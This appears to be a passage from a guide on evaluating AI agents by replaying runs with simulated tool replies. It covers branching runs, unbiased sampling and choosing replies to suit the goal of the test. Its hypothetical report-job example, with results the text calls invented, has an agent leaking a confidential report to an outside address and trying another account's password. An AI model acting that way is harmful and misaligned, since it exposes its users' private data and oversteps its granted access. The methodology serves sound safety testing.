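
### Repeating a run with different replies

When an agent misbehaves after an invented reply, the evaluator can return to the moment before that reply and try others, if the environment was saved at that moment. *Planarian* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that saves an agent's files and running programs, restores them, and starts several branches from the same point. In tests on system and database administration tasks, it added 1% to 3% to task time.

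They also describe an error that could easily affect a repeated test. If an agent changes a remote database and writes a local report about the change, restoring only the local files leaves the database inconsistent with them. In an offline test, the simulator's state record replaces the remote database, so the evaluator has to restore that record too. Otherwise, the record may still include an upload that the agent has not yet made.

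One repeat for each reply is not enough, because the agent's behavior varies too. *Replayable Financial Agents* (2026) describes an agent that handled the same faulty record three times. It quarantined the record each time but passed the case to a human only once.

Suppose the report-job agent read "healthy" and an address outside the company, then uploaded a confidential report. The evaluator goes back to the status query and runs the agent from there 20 times with each of three replies. The results are again invented.

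| Reply to the status query | Runs in which the agent sent the report outside the company |
|---|---|
| "healthy", with an address outside the company | 18 of 20 |
| "healthy", with an address inside the company | 0 of 20 |
| "permission denied" | 0 of 20 |

The agent evidently accepts whatever address the service returns. Whether it would have leaked the report in deployment depends on what the real service would have sent. If the evaluator can't rule out any of the three replies, the chance of a leak in this run could be anywhere from about zero to 90%. If the access records show that the service would have refused the agent's account, only the last row matters for the forecast, though the first row still reveals a weakness the developer should know about.

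Repeating only the runs with misconduct would bias the estimate of misconduct downwards, because it could show whether different replies prevent misconduct but not whether they cause it. In the test of 1,000 runs, 200 continued with invented replies, and 191 of those ended without misconduct. The evaluator should also repeat a random sample of those 191.

The evaluator can also change the model that writes the replies. In *Firefly*, a small model both handled inexact matches and graded the answers. When the researchers replaced it with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the tested agents' success rate rose by 4.2 percentage points on average. The rise might come from the grading, since both roles changed at once. It would be better to change only the model that writes the replies.

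### The report job, call by call

Suppose the evaluator has the company's code from the day of the original request, a record of the old agent's run, and a list of what the agent's account could access that day. The new agent might make the calls below.

| Call | How to answer it | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Open the configuration file | Execute in the copy | The file is in the saved code |
| Query the job's status | Replay "permission denied" | The old agent sent the same query from the same account |
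| Query the status of another job | Invent "permission denied" | The access list shows that the account could not see any job |
| Read an old log and correct the configuration | Execute in the copy | Both files are in the saved code |
| Upload a test report to an address from the log | End the run | Nobody knows whether that address still accepted files |
| Log in with another account's password | End the run | The attempt already shows the misconduct |

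The access list determines the invented reply to the second status query, so that reply is about as reliable as the replay. Without the list, the evaluator could not tell whether the refusal applied to one job or to all of them. The simulator might still write "permission denied", but the evaluator should then log the reply as a guess.

The evaluator can count the password attempt as misconduct without knowing whether the login would have worked. However, ending the run there means the evaluator can't see what the agent would have done next, including whether it would have told its user. The upload is less clearly misconduct, because a test upload may be reasonable if the address belongs to the company and the user wanted the job repaired. The evaluator has to leave the outcome of that run open.

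If the agent reads "permission denied" and asks its user for help, the turn ends the same way the old one did. Every reply here comes from the copy or from a recorded call, so the good result doesn't depend on replies invented by a simulator.

### How the purpose changes the choice

An evaluator who wants to measure ability should execute as many calls as possible, because a false error can make a capable agent fail and a helpful invented reply can make a weak one succeed. The ALFWorld test shows how large the second effect can be. *Qwen-Planner-Agent* (2026) describes a system for training phone agents that takes a similar approach. It runs tasks with clear, repeatable effects mostly in coded environments, uses language models to simulate unusual interactions that have no coded version, and uses real phones for tasks that depend on live services. The researchers do not assume that feedback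 from simulations and real phones is equally reliable.

A test of ability should also accept solutions that the recorded agent did not use. In the report job, the new agent might find the correct destination in a document that the recorded agent never opened. If the document is in the saved code, the copy can supply it. If it is on an outside server, returning an error would penalize the agent for a good idea, so the evaluator should report that run's success as unknown.

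To estimate how often misconduct occurs, the evaluator needs replies in the same proportions as the real system would give. If the status service refuses nine in ten queries from accounts like the agent's, about nine in ten replies should be refusals. Always choosing the most revealing reply would produce a rate that applies to no real deployment. Estimating frequency therefore needs the strictest rule for inventing replies, and the range from stopped runs matters most for this purpose.

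Someone searching for possible failures can invent replies much more freely, because people can later discard any failures that rest on impossible replies. *X-AgentRed* (2026) tests personal agents with 914 simulated tools from 30 services, including email, payments and health care. Claude Opus 4.8 writes every tool reply, based on the scenario's starting state and the history of the service. Recorded replies would be hard to find for so many combinations, and blocking the calls would hide most of the failures.

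In the report job, such an evaluator could answer the status query with "healthy" and an outside address, even though the records show a refusal. If the agent then uploads a confidential report, the run shows that the agent will send private data wherever a service directs it. The evaluator can report this as a possible failure and repeat the test with an address that the real service might return. It should not add the upload to the count of expected leaks.
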